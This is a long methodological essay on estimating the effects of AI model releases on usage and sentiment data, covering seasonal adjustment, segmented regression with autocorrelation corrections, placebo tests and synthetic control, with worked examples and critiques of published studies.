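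BLS's *The challenges of seasonal adjustment for the Current Employment Statistics survey* puts the normal seasonal gain for March at 500,000 to 600,000 jobs, but the figure first published for March 2020 was 360,000. Recalculating the history with the usual settings spread this weakness over the previous five years as well. BLS solved the problem by running the seasonal adjustment program twice, using data up to February 2020 for the months before the pandemic and the full series for the months after. An analyst can do the same with a release date, so that data from after the release doesn't affect the seasonal estimates for the months before it.

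The agencies also had to decide whether to model the shock as an additive outlier (which affects one observation), a level shift (a permanent step) or a temporary change (a jump that fades). Eurostat's *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) advised statisticians to start with an additive outlier and revise the type once more data arrived. It recommended against treating the shock as part of the seasonal pattern, which would imply that the crisis returns every year. Analysts face the same choice after a model release, because a burst of curiosity and a lasting change in use look the same in the first week.

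These precautions don't always make a large difference. *COVID19 and Seasonal Adjustment* compared X-13 and STL with another method, CAMPLET, on Dutch and US data, and found that the adjusted values generally differed little. But the agencies had easier conditions than anyone studying coding agents, with about ten years of data and an obvious shock. A release that raises a metric by 5% may not trigger automatic outlier detection, so the analyst has to enter its date by hand.

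### Jumps that become ramps

A smoother estimates the trend at each date from observations before and after it. Suppose a metric is flat at 100 and a release lifts it to 110 from week 9. A five-week centered moving average gives 102 in week 7, 104 in week 8, 106 in week 9, 108 in week 10 and 110 in week 11. The trend appears to start rising two weeks before the release, and someone reading the chart could wrongly conclude that the model didn't cause the increase.

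Loess behaves in much the same way, and its windows can be very wide. For weekly data with a fixed yearly pattern, R's default trend window is 79 weeks, so a release can affect the estimated trend up to nine months before it happens, though distant weeks get little weight. The ramp also adds to the leak described above, because the trend is too high just before the jump and too low just after it. This leaves a dip and then a bump in the detrended data, and both feed into STL's seasonal estimates for those weeks of the year.

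Wen, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *RobustSTL*, classify STL and most of its competitors as unable to follow an abrupt change in trend. Their method penalizes absolute rather than squared changes in the trend. A squared penalty is 100 for a single jump of 10 but only 10 for ten steps of 1, so it favors a gradual ramp. An absolute penalty is 10 in both cases, so the fit to the data has more influence on which shape is chosen. This is useful for finding jumps at unknown dates. When the release date is known, it's simpler to include a step at that date in the statistical model.

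### Holidays that move

STL matches weeks by their position in the year, so it compares week 16 of one year with week 16 of the next. Easter Sunday fell in week 16 of 2025 and week 14 of 2026. If Easter lowers an agent's use by 15 units, averaging the two years gives a seasonal dip of 7.5 in both weeks. After adjustment, week 14 of 2026 still looks 7.5 too low, and week 16 looks 7.5 too high. A model released in week 16 would therefore appear to have increased use, when the rise came entirely from the date of Easter.

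The remedy is an indicator that follows the holiday to whichever week it falls in. X-12 already had such terms built in for Easter, Labor Day and Thanksgiving. A holiday's effect is harder to estimate when a shock occurs at the same time. Monsell (2021), in *Time Series Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic at BLS*, describes a survey of working hours for which BLS had used a separate term for every occurrence of five holidays, 35 terms for 2003 to 2019. This stopped working in 2020 because the model could not estimate separate pandemic and Easter effects from a single month. BLS grouped the terms so that all the Easters shared one effect, which could be estimated from earlier years. The grouped version also fitted the pre-pandemic data better. Grouping helps much less for an agent with only one earlier Easter.

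The daily cycle can move too. Wen and colleagues give the example of a pattern that reaches the same point at 1:00 p.m. one day and 12:30 p.m. another. Their method looks for similar values in a window around each time of day instead of at exactly the same minute. Gaining users in a new time zone could cause a lasting shift in a coding agent's daily cycle.

### Growth that changes the season

Whether an additive or multiplicative seasonal pattern fits depends on who the new users are. Suppose an agent handles 100 requests on a weekday and 30 on a Saturday, all from office workers, and its weekday use then doubles. If the new users are office workers too, Saturday rises to 60, as the multiplicative pattern predicts. If they are hobbyists who send 100 requests every day of the week, Saturday rises to 130, as the additive pattern predicts. An analyst who applies the wrong pattern would wrongly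 attribute a large change in Saturday use to the new model.

The US Labor Department had this problem with claims for unemployment benefits, which had never gone much above 750,000 a week before they passed 6 million in spring 2020. Its multiplicative factors scaled the ordinary seasonal swing up with the total, although the pandemic layoffs didn't follow the usual calendar. The department switched to additive factors (Axios, *Labor Department admits seasonal adjustment distorted unemployment data*, 2020). When Monsell simulated a similar jump of 20 million in the number of unemployed people, multiplicative adjustment moved the series by 1 to 2 million, compared with a median of 400,000 over the previous ten years.

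Slower changes also cause trouble. In Wright's example, employment at courier companies began to surge every December as people did more of their Christmas shopping online. The filter adapted slowly to the new pattern, so the adjusted series still had a spike each December. A shorter seasonal window would have adapted sooner but absorbed more of the 2008 crash. Wright prefers longer windows for employment data. His typical error in forecasting a year ahead was 1.73% with the standard settings, 1.66% with a seasonal pattern held constant over the whole sample, and 2.42% without seasonal adjustment. Adjusting at all therefore mattered much more than the choice of window.

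Coding agent use probably has less stable seasonal patterns than national employment, because the users change quickly. The best protection against this is to decompose each group of users separately and add up the results, as BLS does with industries. For instance, individual subscribers and corporate accounts would each keep their own weekend pattern even as their shares of the total changed.

### Adjusting first or estimating everything together

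Many analysts seasonally adjust a series first and study the release afterward, which is convenient because one adjusted series can serve many purposes. But the first stage estimates the seasonal pattern without any information about the release, which is why half of the effect disappeared in the example. The second stage then treats the adjusted numbers as observations, so the final margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the seasonal estimate. Methods like X-12 don't directly produce a margin of error for that estimate.

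The alternative is to put the holiday and the release into one model:

Y = trend + γ·(holiday) + δ·(release) + error

In the example, last year's holiday weeks give γ = −15. This year's give γ + δ = 0, so δ = 15, which recovers the whole effect. That effect still combines the new model and the price cut. X-13 takes a middle course by estimating outliers and calendar effects in a regression before it calculates the seasonal component. For weekly unemployment claims, BLS has developed a single model that estimates the seasonal component, calendar effects and outliers together.

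A compromise is to estimate the seasonal pattern from data before the release and project it forward, which Eurostat accepted as a valid alternative during the pandemic. This keeps the effect of the release out of the seasonal estimate, but it assumes that new users follow the same seasonal pattern as old ones. Whichever method a company uses, it should also publish the unadjusted series, as Wright urges statistical agencies to do, so that others can try a different method.

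A single model cannot supply information that the data lack. Suppose we have only this year's data and the release comes at the start of the holiday in week 11 instead of in week 9. The two holiday weeks then show only that γ + δ = 0. A holiday effect of −15 and a release effect of +15 fit perfectly, but so do 0 and 0, or −30 and +30. A regression would either give no answer or report a very large margin of error, and both results would correctly reflect that the data can't separate the two effects.

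When a model release falls close to a holiday, data from later weeks can separate their effects only if the release's effect lasts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on a Monday, three days before Thanksgiving in the United States. A permanent rise in American use would still be visible in the following weeks. But if the release caused only a burst of experimentation that ended by the weekend, no seasonal method could separate it from the holiday's effect using that year's data alone.

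## Segmented regression around a release date

Segmented regression, also called interrupted time series analysis, models the effect of a release with two terms, one for a sudden step at a known date and one for a change in the growth rate afterward. A regression needs terms like these to estimate the effects of a release and a holiday together. Health researchers have long used the method to evaluate new policies and treatments, and some researchers now apply it to AI models.

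### The model

For a release at time T, the model is:

Y_t = b0 + b1·t + b2·D_t + b3·(t − T)·D_t + e_t

Y_t is the metric in week t, and D_t is 0 before the release and 1 from week T onward. The pre-release trend has starting level b0 and weekly growth b1. The level change, b2, is the size of the step in week T. The slope change, b3, is the weekly growth after the release minus the weekly growth before it. The error, e_t, is the deviation of Y_t from the two lines.

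The counterfactual is the pre-release line, b0 + b1·t, extended past the release. The estimated effect in week t is b2 + b3·(t − T), which changes from week to week unless b3 is zero. A single-number estimate is either the effect in a chosen week or the average over a stated period.

### A holiday that looks like fading novelty

In the constructed example, weeks 1 to 8 lie exactly on the line 100 + t, so b0 is 100 and b1 is 1. The values for weeks 9 to 12 are 124, 125, 111 and 112. The best straight line through them starts at 125.5 in week 9 and falls by 5 a week. Extending the first line gives 109 in week 9, so the level change is 125.5 − 109 = 16.5, and the slope change is −5 − 1 = −6.

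The model and the price cut together added a constant 15, and the decline in the estimated effect comes entirely from the holiday, which falls in the last two weeks of the data. Someone reading this result would probably conclude instead that users rushed to try the new model and then lost interest, leaving no effect by week 12. The estimated effects for the four weeks are 16.5, 10.5, 4.5 and −1.5. They average 7.5, the same as the estimate from the simple forecast of the old trend, so the extra coefficient hasn't removed any of the error.

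Adding a term for the holiday, g·H_t, where H_t is 1 in weeks 11 and 12, solves the problem:

| Coefficient | Without holiday term | With holiday term |
|---|---|---|
| Level change (b2) | 16.5 | 15 |
| Slope change (b3) | −6 | 0 |
| Holiday (g) | – | −15 |

In noisy data, the holiday term makes the estimate of the slope change less precise, because the slope after the release now depends on only two comparisons, week 9 with week 10 and week 11 with week 12. If random noise moves each week's value by about 3, the standard error of the slope change (the typical size of its error) rises from 1.4 to 3.0.

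If an analyst writes the slope term as b3·t·D_t, without subtracting T, the fitted lines stay the same but b2 becomes the gap between them at week 0. In the first fit, b2 would be 70.5 instead of 16.5, and a careless reader could mistake 70.5 for the size of the jump.

### Autocorrelation

Ordinary regression assumes that each week's error is independent of the last. Usage data rarely behave that way, because a large customer's project or a wave of publicity can keep a metric high for several weeks. The simplest description of this autocorrelation is:

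e_t = ρ·e_(t−1) + w_t

Here ρ is the correlation between neighboring errors, and w_t is fresh noise. In a long series, the variance of an average is (1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. At ρ = 0.6 this is 1.6 ÷ 0.4 = 4, so the standard error doubles, and 100 weeks estimate the average about as precisely as 25 independent ones would. An analyst who ignores this would report 95% confidence intervals half as wide as they should be. Those intervals would contain the true value only about 67% of the time, so an effect of zero would look statistically significant in about one case in three.

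Using daily instead of weekly data gives seven times as many observations but much less than seven times as much information. If neighboring days correlate at 0.9, an average over 84 days is about as precise as an average over 5 independent days.

Statisticians use several corrections:

- Newey-West keeps the coefficients of the ordinary regression and recalculates their standard errors, allowing for correlation between errors up to a chosen number of periods apart.
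- Prais-Winsten estimates ρ from the residuals, subtracts ρ times the previous value from each observation, and fits the regression again. It repeats this until ρ stops changing.
- Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) allows for the fact that the regression has already used up some of the data on its coefficients, which makes its estimate of ρ less biased. The Satterthwaite adjustment widens its intervals further in short series.
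- A regression with ARIMA errors estimates the coefficients and the error process together, and can handle more complicated patterns than a link between neighbors.

Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, compared these methods on simulated data, with 10,000 series for each of 800 combinations of effect size, autocorrelation (ρ) and length, from 6 to 100 points. Every method estimated the level and slope changes correctly on average, but most underestimated the uncertainty. All of them underestimated ρ in short series, probably because the fitted line follows some of the slow drift, leaving less of it in the residuals.

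Ordinary regression got worse as autocorrelated series grew longer, and Newey-West was only slightly better. REML with the Satterthwaite adjustment was the only correction whose intervals reached the nominal 95% coverage, though its coverage was sometimes too high and it missed real effects. Turner and colleagues recommend ordinary regression for series of about 12 points or fewer, where every correction does more harm than good, and REML for longer ones. They suggest at least 24 points. In *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*, Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023) tested three of the methods on 20 simulated patterns of autocorrelation and prefer Prais-Winsten. Since these recommendations differ, it seems sensible to run two methods and report the wider interval.

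The choice can decide whether a result counts as significant. Turner and colleagues reanalyzed a hospital's monthly rate of *C. difficile* infections, with 10 months before the hospital began cleaning rooms with bleach and 24 months after:

| Method | Level change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Newey-West | −0.44 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary regression | −0.44 | 0.008 |
| Prais-Winsten | −0.42 | 0.014 |
| REML | −0.37 | 0.044 |
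| ARIMA errors | −0.42 | 0.079 |
| REML with Satterthwaite | −0.37 | 0.095 |

The estimates barely differ, but the p-values fall on both sides of the usual threshold of 0.05.

Some analysts first run the Durbin-Watson test for autocorrelation and apply a correction only if the test finds some. This is a bad idea with short series. In the simulations with 48 points and a true ρ of 0.2, the test detected the autocorrelation 7% of the time.

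### When the old trend is the wrong counterfactual

Correcting for autocorrelation makes the margin of error more accurate, but it doesn't fix a wrong counterfactual. Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, measured how large the resulting error can be in a case where a randomized experiment had already measured the effect. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Over the next 19 months, the winners made 0.101 more emergency room visits per person than the losers, an increase of about 10%.

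Baicker and Svoronos then fitted a segmented regression to the winners alone, using 31 two-week periods before the lottery and 41 after. They estimated that winning had cut visits by 0.280 per person, an effect that was large and statistically significant but in the wrong direction.

Most of the error came from their slope coefficient. The level change was −0.0008 visits per period, which adds up to −0.034 over 41 periods. The slope change was −0.0003, but its effect grows with every period, so it is multiplied by 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820. That comes to −0.246, almost 90% of the total.

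Visits had been rising before the lottery, and the regression assumed that they would have kept rising. Baicker and Svoronos think the rise reflected who had signed up. Hospitals were probably encouraging emergency patients to apply, so many applicants had recently been ill. Economists call this kind of problem Ashenfelter's dip, because people's earnings tend to fall just before they join a job training program. Data on coding agents may have a similar problem. People may switch to a new model in its first week because they've just started a big project, in which case their use would climb before the switch and fall back later whatever the model was like.

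The usual checks did little to reveal the error. The estimate was −0.291 after controlling for flu and −0.228 when each group's data started from its own notification date. Treating the sign-up period as a separate segment brought it to −0.069, which was not significantly different from zero. A plain before-and-after comparison was more accurate than any of these, at about +0.04. Similar estimates from several versions of a model aren't reassuring if they all rely on the same faulty trend.

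Interrupted time series did better in earlier work that Baicker and Svoronos cite. Fretheim and colleagues reanalyzed randomized trials of nine changes to how clinics worked and found that the method agreed with the trials in all but one case. Baicker and Svoronos suggest that it is safer for local changes, because fewer other events affect the outcome and those events are easier to identify. By that standard, a model release that reaches millions of users in a market full of other launches is closer to the Oregon case.

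### How much data to use on each side

Using only data close to the release avoids a long extrapolation. It also makes the method resemble regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a threshold, such as students who barely passed an exam and students who barely failed. In *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, Hausman and Rapson (2017) examine studies in which the threshold is a date. They note that many of these studies follow a single series, with no differences between units to compare at a given moment, and use observations far from the threshold.

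This is hard to avoid. A researcher can add schools to get more students near the pass mark, but nobody can add days to the week before a release. The window therefore has to be wider, which makes the result depend more on the shape of the trend. Suppose the eight pre-release weeks in the constructed example had independent noise with a standard deviation of about 2. Even if the old trend had continued, the standard error of the counterfactual would be 2.4 in week 12 and 7.3 in week 28, compared with the model's true effect of 10.

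Baicker and Svoronos give an example of how much the result can depend on the years included. Using yearly data on emergency visits in Oregon from 2001 to 2010, with a break in 2008, they estimated a slope change of −18.3 visits per 1,000 people. Adding data for 2011 to 2013 changed the estimate to +0.7.

Very short windows are also a problem for AI products because the first days after a release are rarely typical. Users are curious, servers may be overloaded, and some features may be missing. Even an accurate result for the first week can be a poor guide to the next three months.

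### Which date to use

An analyst can put the break at the announcement, the public release or the exposure date, and the choice can change the result. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) found in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* that the share of Reddit posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points after OpenAI released GPT-4o. This was mainly because OpenAI had demonstrated real-time voice and video features that people couldn't use yet. A break at the release date would therefore be too early for a metric of voice use.

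For most deployment metrics the exposure date is the right choice, since a model can't change the behavior of an agent that isn't running on it. The announcement can also matter, because people may act in anticipation. Baicker and Svoronos give the example of smokers who stock up before a cigarette tax. Users of a coding agent might do the opposite and save big jobs for a model they know is coming. Suppose this lowers the metric by 5 in weeks 7 and 8 of the constructed example. The fitted trend then flattens from 1 a week to about 0.3, and the counterfactual is 4.5 too low in week 9 and 6.6 too low in week 12. This would make the release look better than it was, even if the postponed jobs added nothing to the metric after the release. Leaving out the weeks between the announcement and the release avoids this but shortens the pre-period.

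Gradual uptake is a more common problem. Suppose a model adds 10 tool calls a week for everyone who uses it, and a fifth of all users switch to it each week. The average per user is 2 above its old level in the first week, 4 in the second, and 10 by the fifth. Segmented regression with a break at the release gives a jump of 2 and a slope change of +2 a week. The slope change looks like people learning to get more out of the model, although the model's effect on each user never changed.

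If the company records which model handled each request, the analyst can replace D_t with the share of traffic on the new model. The coefficient is then 10, the true effect per user. This works only if people who switch early would respond to the new model like everyone else. Aligning each user's data by the date they first got the new model has the same weakness when users choose that date. It's more convincing when the company picks the date, for example by changing the default model for everyone overnight.

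### Searching for a break and testing placebo dates

Analysts can also let the data pick the date. The usual method tests for a break at every date in a range and keeps the largest test statistic:

largest S = maximum of S(b) over all candidate dates b

This maximum needs a stricter threshold than a test at one date chosen in advance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tests at neighboring dates overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it's still well above 5%.

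In the Oregon data, the search found the strongest break on 31 December 2007, just before sign-up started, rather than at the lottery. This was a warning that something else had changed the series before the lottery, but a search can't identify the cause of a break.

Placebo tests also work with segmented regression. In the constructed example, a false release in week 5 gives a level change and a slope change of exactly zero, whereas the before-and-after method found an effect of 4, so the segmented regression handles the trend correctly. Without a holiday term, it still gets the effect of the real release wrong, and this placebo test can't detect the error because weeks 1 to 8 contain no holiday. The same week as the real release, one year earlier, would be a better placebo date if the data go back that far.

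With enough placebo dates, an analyst can see how often the method produces an effect as large as the one at the real date. If 19 placebo dates all give smaller effects, the real date ranks first out of 20. This is only roughly a 5% result, because windows around nearby dates share most of their data. Baicker and Svoronos similarly tested for breaks at a series of other dates and found 11 significant ones before the lottery and six after it. When a series seems to break this often, a break at a particular date isn't good evidence that an event on that date caused it.

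### GPT-5 in a companion community

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and, with little warning, replaced GPT-4o with it in ChatGPT. This suits a segmented regression fairly well, because most users were exposed to the new model soon after its release and few chose when to switch. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied the effect on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for people who have romantic relationships with chatbots. They collected 41,867 posts and comments and used a word list to score how pleasant the language was each day and how much control it expressed.

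The pleasantness and control scores had both been rising slowly before the release. Afterward, pleasantness went from growing by 0.00017 a day to falling by 0.00033, and control also began to fall. The immediate jump was small. Posts about model changes took up a much larger share of the discussion, and posts sharing images and creative prompts took up less. Creative posts may have lost share only because the added posts about model changes diluted them, as new users can dilute coursework's share of Claude conversations.

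People in the community clearly noticed the update, and some described in interviews for the same study how much it upset them. The gradual decline in mood is harder to attribute. The data show a small jump followed by a long slide, whereas a forced replacement should cause a sudden drop. The community's mood may have worsened slowly as people gave up on restoring their companions. The slide could also reflect later changes, such as stricter guardrails, another complaint in the interviews. A model with a single break attributes the whole change to 7 August.

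Sampling may have exaggerated the change. Lee and colleagues collected up to 1,000 posts from each of Reddit's lists of the highest-scoring and newest posts, then added more from the same users. They did this in the last months of 2025, so the newest posts probably all came from after the release. Posts from before the release would then be mostly popular ones, which may well be more cheerful than everyday posts. Lee and colleagues don't mention a placebo date or a correction for autocorrelation in their description of the method. Repeating the analysis with a false release date, such as June 2025, would have been an easy way to test whether the sampling alone could change the trend.

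### Coding agents and new software packages

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, used a longer series to study whether people are creating more software. They counted the new packages that developers published each month in four public registries, including PyPI for Python and crates.io for Rust. Their model has one break in December 2022, just after ChatGPT was released, and another in February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. It uses the logarithm of each count, a term for each month of the year, and Newey-West standard errors that allow for correlation over 12 months.

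Growth sped up after February 2025 in all four registries. After the researchers screened out many short-lived packages, the slope rose by 17.9 log points a year for PyPI and 119.6 for crates.io. For crates.io, this means the number of new packages grew each year by a factor about 3.3 times as large as on the earlier trend.

With more than ten years of monthly data, ordinary seasonality isn't a plausible explanation. Chance is also implausible. Simulations by Turner and colleagues suggest that Newey-West intervals are too narrow, but both estimates would still be more than two standard errors from zero if the true standard errors were twice as large as estimated.

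The date of the break is much less certain. Malo and colleagues moved the second break month by month from August 2024 to August 2025, six months on either side of their chosen date. The slope change stayed positive throughout, ranging from 12.6 to 25.6 for PyPI and from 82.0 to 177.6 for crates.io. The best-fitting month was August 2024 for PyPI, May 2025 for RubyGems, and August 2025 for crates.io and Packagist. Three of these four dates are at the edge of the range, so the best dates for those registries may lie outside it. PyPI's growth seems to have picked up before Claude Code existed.

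The estimated immediate drop of about 24% in new Rust packages in February 2025 also suggests that the break is misplaced. It's hard to see why a coding agent would cause such a drop, but a straight line fitted after the assumed break would produce one if growth sped up some months later.

Leaving out one event can also change the estimate for another. When the model includes only the December 2022 break, the growth of screened Rust packages rises by a statistically insignificant 9 points a year after ChatGPT. When the model also includes the 2025 break, the same coefficient is −19.3 and highly significant. Without the second break, the rapid growth of 2025 and 2026 raised the fitted line for the whole period after ChatGPT.

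Malo and colleagues don't claim that agents caused the acceleration, and they note that spam, registry policies and a changing population of developers could also have contributed. Their design provides good evidence that package creation accelerated at some point around 2025, but it can't link the acceleration to a particular product, let alone to one model.

### Windows sized by the gap between releases

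Rahimzadeh and colleagues analyzed 35 releases by six companies, using Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. They had a language model label each post as positive, neutral or negative toward the AI system it mentioned, then compared the shares before and after each release without fitting a trend. To keep other releases out of the comparison, they set the window on each side to the shortest gap between two consecutive releases by the same company. The windows were 55 days for Anthropic, 104 for Google and 131 for xAI. For OpenAI they used the second-shortest gap, 46 days, because two of its models came out within days of each other.

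The share of negative posts rose by 10.3 points after GPT-5 and fell by 10.5 after Claude 4. Leaving out a trend term makes little difference here. OpenAI's negative share grew by about 0.12 points a week over the whole period, which accounts for only 0.8 points of the rise between the two windows. Anthropic's long-term decline accounts for about 1 point of the fall.

The significance tests treat every post as independent, although Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the same people post repeatedly and that discussions come in bursts. If the true standard errors are twice those reported, the GPT-5 result is still far outside the range of chance, but the smaller drop of 2.5 points after GPT-4.1 is no longer highly significant.

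The jump for GPT-5 is much clearer than the one Lee and colleagues found, perhaps because the two studies measure different things. A word list would probably score a post about how much someone loved GPT-4o as pleasant, while a model classifying the writer's opinion of GPT-5 could label it negative.

The main weakness of the windows is that they include the effects of other events. Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release after which opinion became significantly worse, with negative posts up 6.4 points. Anthropic had announced weekly usage limits about two weeks before the release, and they took effect about three weeks after it. A bug also lowered the quality of Claude Opus 4.1's answers from 28 to 31 August. The long window around Google's Gemini 2.5 includes an updated version of the model, the company's annual developer conference and a change to free access.

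The rule for choosing windows creates another problem. Claude 4.5 came out exactly 55 days after Claude 4.1, so the same 2,695 posts count as "after" Claude 4.1 and "before" Claude 4.5. The limits and the bug made that period unusually negative, which made Claude 4.1 look bad and Claude 4.5 look good. The negative share rose by 6.4 points and then fell by 7.7, ending only 1.3 points below where it started. Part of the improvement after Claude 4.5 therefore came from the end of that unusually negative period, not from the new model.

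Rahimzadeh and colleagues also checked whether shorter windows gave similar changes in the topics people discussed. At 60% of the original length, the correlation with the main results was at least 0.73 for all six releases they examined. At 20%, it fell to 0.30 for Claude 4 and 0.28 for DeepSeek R1. They attribute the weak matches to small samples. This is convincing for DeepSeek R1, which had only 24 posts before the release, but Claude 4 had 236, so first reactions to it may have differed from later ones. The check helps answer the charge that the researchers picked a convenient window length, but it can't separate the release's effect from that of an event so close to the release that it falls inside every window.

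Placebo dates could show how much opinion shifts in an ordinary month, but they require stretches without a release. There were none around Claude 4.1 and 4.5, because one window ended where the next began. The study's posts about six companies over the same period are another source of information about those weeks, but its tests compare each company only with its own past.

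## Synthetic control and other comparison series

Segmented regression can separate the effect of a release from that of another event in the same weeks only if the analyst knows about the other event and has enough data to estimate its effect. Comparison series relax this requirement because an event such as a holiday also affects the use of other products.

A single rival rarely has the same level and growth as the product with the new model, and an analyst who picks one by judgment may choose the one that gives the most interesting answer. Synthetic control replaces part of this judgment with a calculation. It takes a set of unaffected series, called the donor pool, and finds the weighted average that best reproduces the affected series before the event. That average serves as the counterfactual.

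Economists developed synthetic control for events that happen to one region or country. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, estimated that by 2000 a tobacco control program had lowered annual cigarette sales in California by about 26 packs per person. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, illustrates the method with the German reunification of 1990. No single country had an economy like West Germany's, so the comparison is a mix of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands, which closely tracked West Germany's GDP per person for the three decades before reunification. The other eleven countries in the comparison pool got a weight of zero.

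### Choosing the weights

In its simplest form, the method solves this problem:

choose w_1, …, w_J to minimize Σ (Y_t − Σ w_j·X_jt)² over the pre-period, with every w_j ≥ 0 and Σ w_j = 1

Y_t is the affected metric in week t, X_jt is the same metric for donor j, and w_j is that donor's weight. The two conditions on the weights make the result a true average, which can never be above the highest donor or below the lowest. The typical size of the mismatch that remains is the root mean squared prediction error:

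RMSPE = √[(1/T₀) · Σ (Y_t − Σ w_j·X_jt)²]

T₀ is the number of weeks in the pre-period. The weights stay fixed after the release, and the estimated effect in each week is the metric minus its synthetic control.

In the constructed example, the agent's metric follows 100 + t before the release in week 9. Two other agents, P at 80 + t and Q at 120 + t, have no release or price change and lose the same 15 in the holiday of weeks 11 and 12. Equal weights give 0.5 × (80 + t) + 0.5 × (120 + t) = 100 + t, which matches the agent's metric exactly before the release, so the RMSPE is 0. Weights of 0.6 on P and 0.4 on Q would give 96 + t and an RMSPE of 4.

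| Week | Observed | P | Q | Synthetic control | Gap | Gap if Q loses 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 124 | 89 | 129 | 109 | 15 | 18 |
| 10 | 125 | 90 | 130 | 110 | 15 | 18 |
| 11 | 111 | 76 | 116 | 96 | 15 | 18 |
| 12 | 112 | 77 | 117 | 97 | 15 | 18 |

The gap is 15 in every week after the release. The holiday doesn't affect the gap, even though the pre-period contains no holiday and the analyst never entered one. The 15 still includes the effects of both the new model and the price cut, because neither donor cut its price.

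The last column changes one assumption. Some of Q's heaviest users move to the new model, which lowers Q's average by 6 from week 9. The synthetic control falls by half of that, and the gap rises to 18. This is interference, an effect of the release on a series that was supposed to be unaffected. In general:

estimated effect = true effect − weighted average of the release's effects on the donors

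Here that is 15 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−6)) = 18. *Learning about Treatment Effects in Panels under Unknown Interference* (2026) gives the equivalent result for difference-in-differences, which subtracts the average change in the comparison group.

An analyst who knows which donors have the most weight can often work out the direction of the error. Austria may have lost demand and investment when West Germany turned toward the east. In that case the synthetic West Germany was too poor, and the estimated cost of reunification was, as Abadie points out, too small. If a successful AI model takes users from its donors, its estimated gain will be too large. A release can also increase use of rival models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that use of both open and closed models on OpenRouter surged after DeepSeek released R1. If R1's publicity caused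 some of the growth in closed models, a synthetic control built from them would understate R1's effect.

### Judging the gap

A gap of 15 means little if the method often produces gaps that large by accident. The standard check is a placebo test on each donor. The analyst pretends that donor 1 had the release, builds a synthetic version of it from the other series, records the gap, and does the same for every other donor. Some donors will fit badly from the start, so Abadie and colleagues compare ratios instead of raw gaps:

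r = RMSPE after the release ÷ RMSPE before it

Suppose the affected agent has an RMSPE of 2 before the release and 15 after, and one donor has 6 before and 18 after. The donor's later gap is larger, but its ratio is only 3, compared with 7.5 for the agent. The p-value is the share of all the series, including the agent's, whose ratio is at least as large as the agent's. The lowest possible p-value is 0.1 with nine donors and 0.33 with the two donors in the constructed example, even though their match is perfect.

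This p-value comes from a true randomized test only if the release was equally likely to happen to any of the series. Companies choose when to release models, so it's better to treat the p-value as a measure of how unusual the gap is. The test is also less sensitive if some donors had releases of their own, because their placebo gaps then include real effects.

Backdating repeats the placebo-date test but refits the weights to the shorter pre-period. When Abadie and colleagues pretended that German reunification had happened in 1980, the synthetic control still tracked West Germany through the 1980s, and the gap opened only around 1990. A leave-one-out test drops each donor in turn. The conclusion about Germany did not depend on any single donor country.

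Leave-one-out tests are especially useful when several sets of weights fit equally well. *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy* (2026) shows that this happens when donors are so similar that an analyst can shift weight among them without changing the fit. With a third agent, R, at 100 + t in the constructed example, equal weights on P and Q match the pre-period perfectly, and so does a weight of 1 on R. If Q loses 6 to the new model, the equal weights give a gap of 18 and the weight on R gives a gap of 15, and the pre-period provides no reason to prefer either. Dropping Q would therefore change an estimate of 18 to 15 with no loss of fit. Abadie recommends investigating such a change, since it may mean that something else happened to the dropped donor. He also describes a version of the method that penalizes donors for being individually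 unlike the affected series, which would choose R here.

A good fit before the event doesn't guarantee a good forecast after it. Ferguson and Ross (2021), in *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error*, used data from the California tobacco study to run placebo tests on Virginia and Delaware, which didn't have California's program. Both states' synthetic controls fitted well before 1989 but predicted sales in 2000 poorly. For Virginia, another set of weights would have predicted 2000 exactly with only a slightly worse fit beforehand. Ferguson and Ross therefore suggest reporting the range of effects that are possible if the affected unit's weights are no further from correct than a given donor's weights turned out to be. When they applied this to several well-known studies, the ranges broadly confirmed the original conclusions.

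### How much AI models take from one another

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, provides early evidence on the size of the interference between AI products. He collected daily token counts for 249 models on OpenRouter from 11 January to 11 April 2025 and looked at how use of existing models changed when a new one came out. He assumes that no other event of similar importance, such as a large app starting to use OpenRouter, affected demand at the same time, and that the release itself did not bring people to OpenRouter or drive them away.

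Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. Use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell as use of the new model grew, while use of DeepSeek's model, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released on 5 February, quickly overtook the comparison models, but use of those models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, did not fall at the same time. Fradkin suggests that Gemini 2.0 Flash greatly expanded the market.

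The evidence for replacement within the Claude family is good, because use of the old model fell just as use of the new one rose. The evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash added demand is weaker. OpenRouter's total traffic grew from about 50 billion to more than 250 billion tokens a day in those three months, so a rival whose use held steady may have missed out on customers it would otherwise have gained. If a model would have grown from 100 to 150 without the release but stayed at 100, the release made its use a third lower than it would have been, even though its chart is flat. The second assumption is also doubtful for this release, because a developer who had been using a model directly from its maker and joined OpenRouter to try Gemini would count as new demand.

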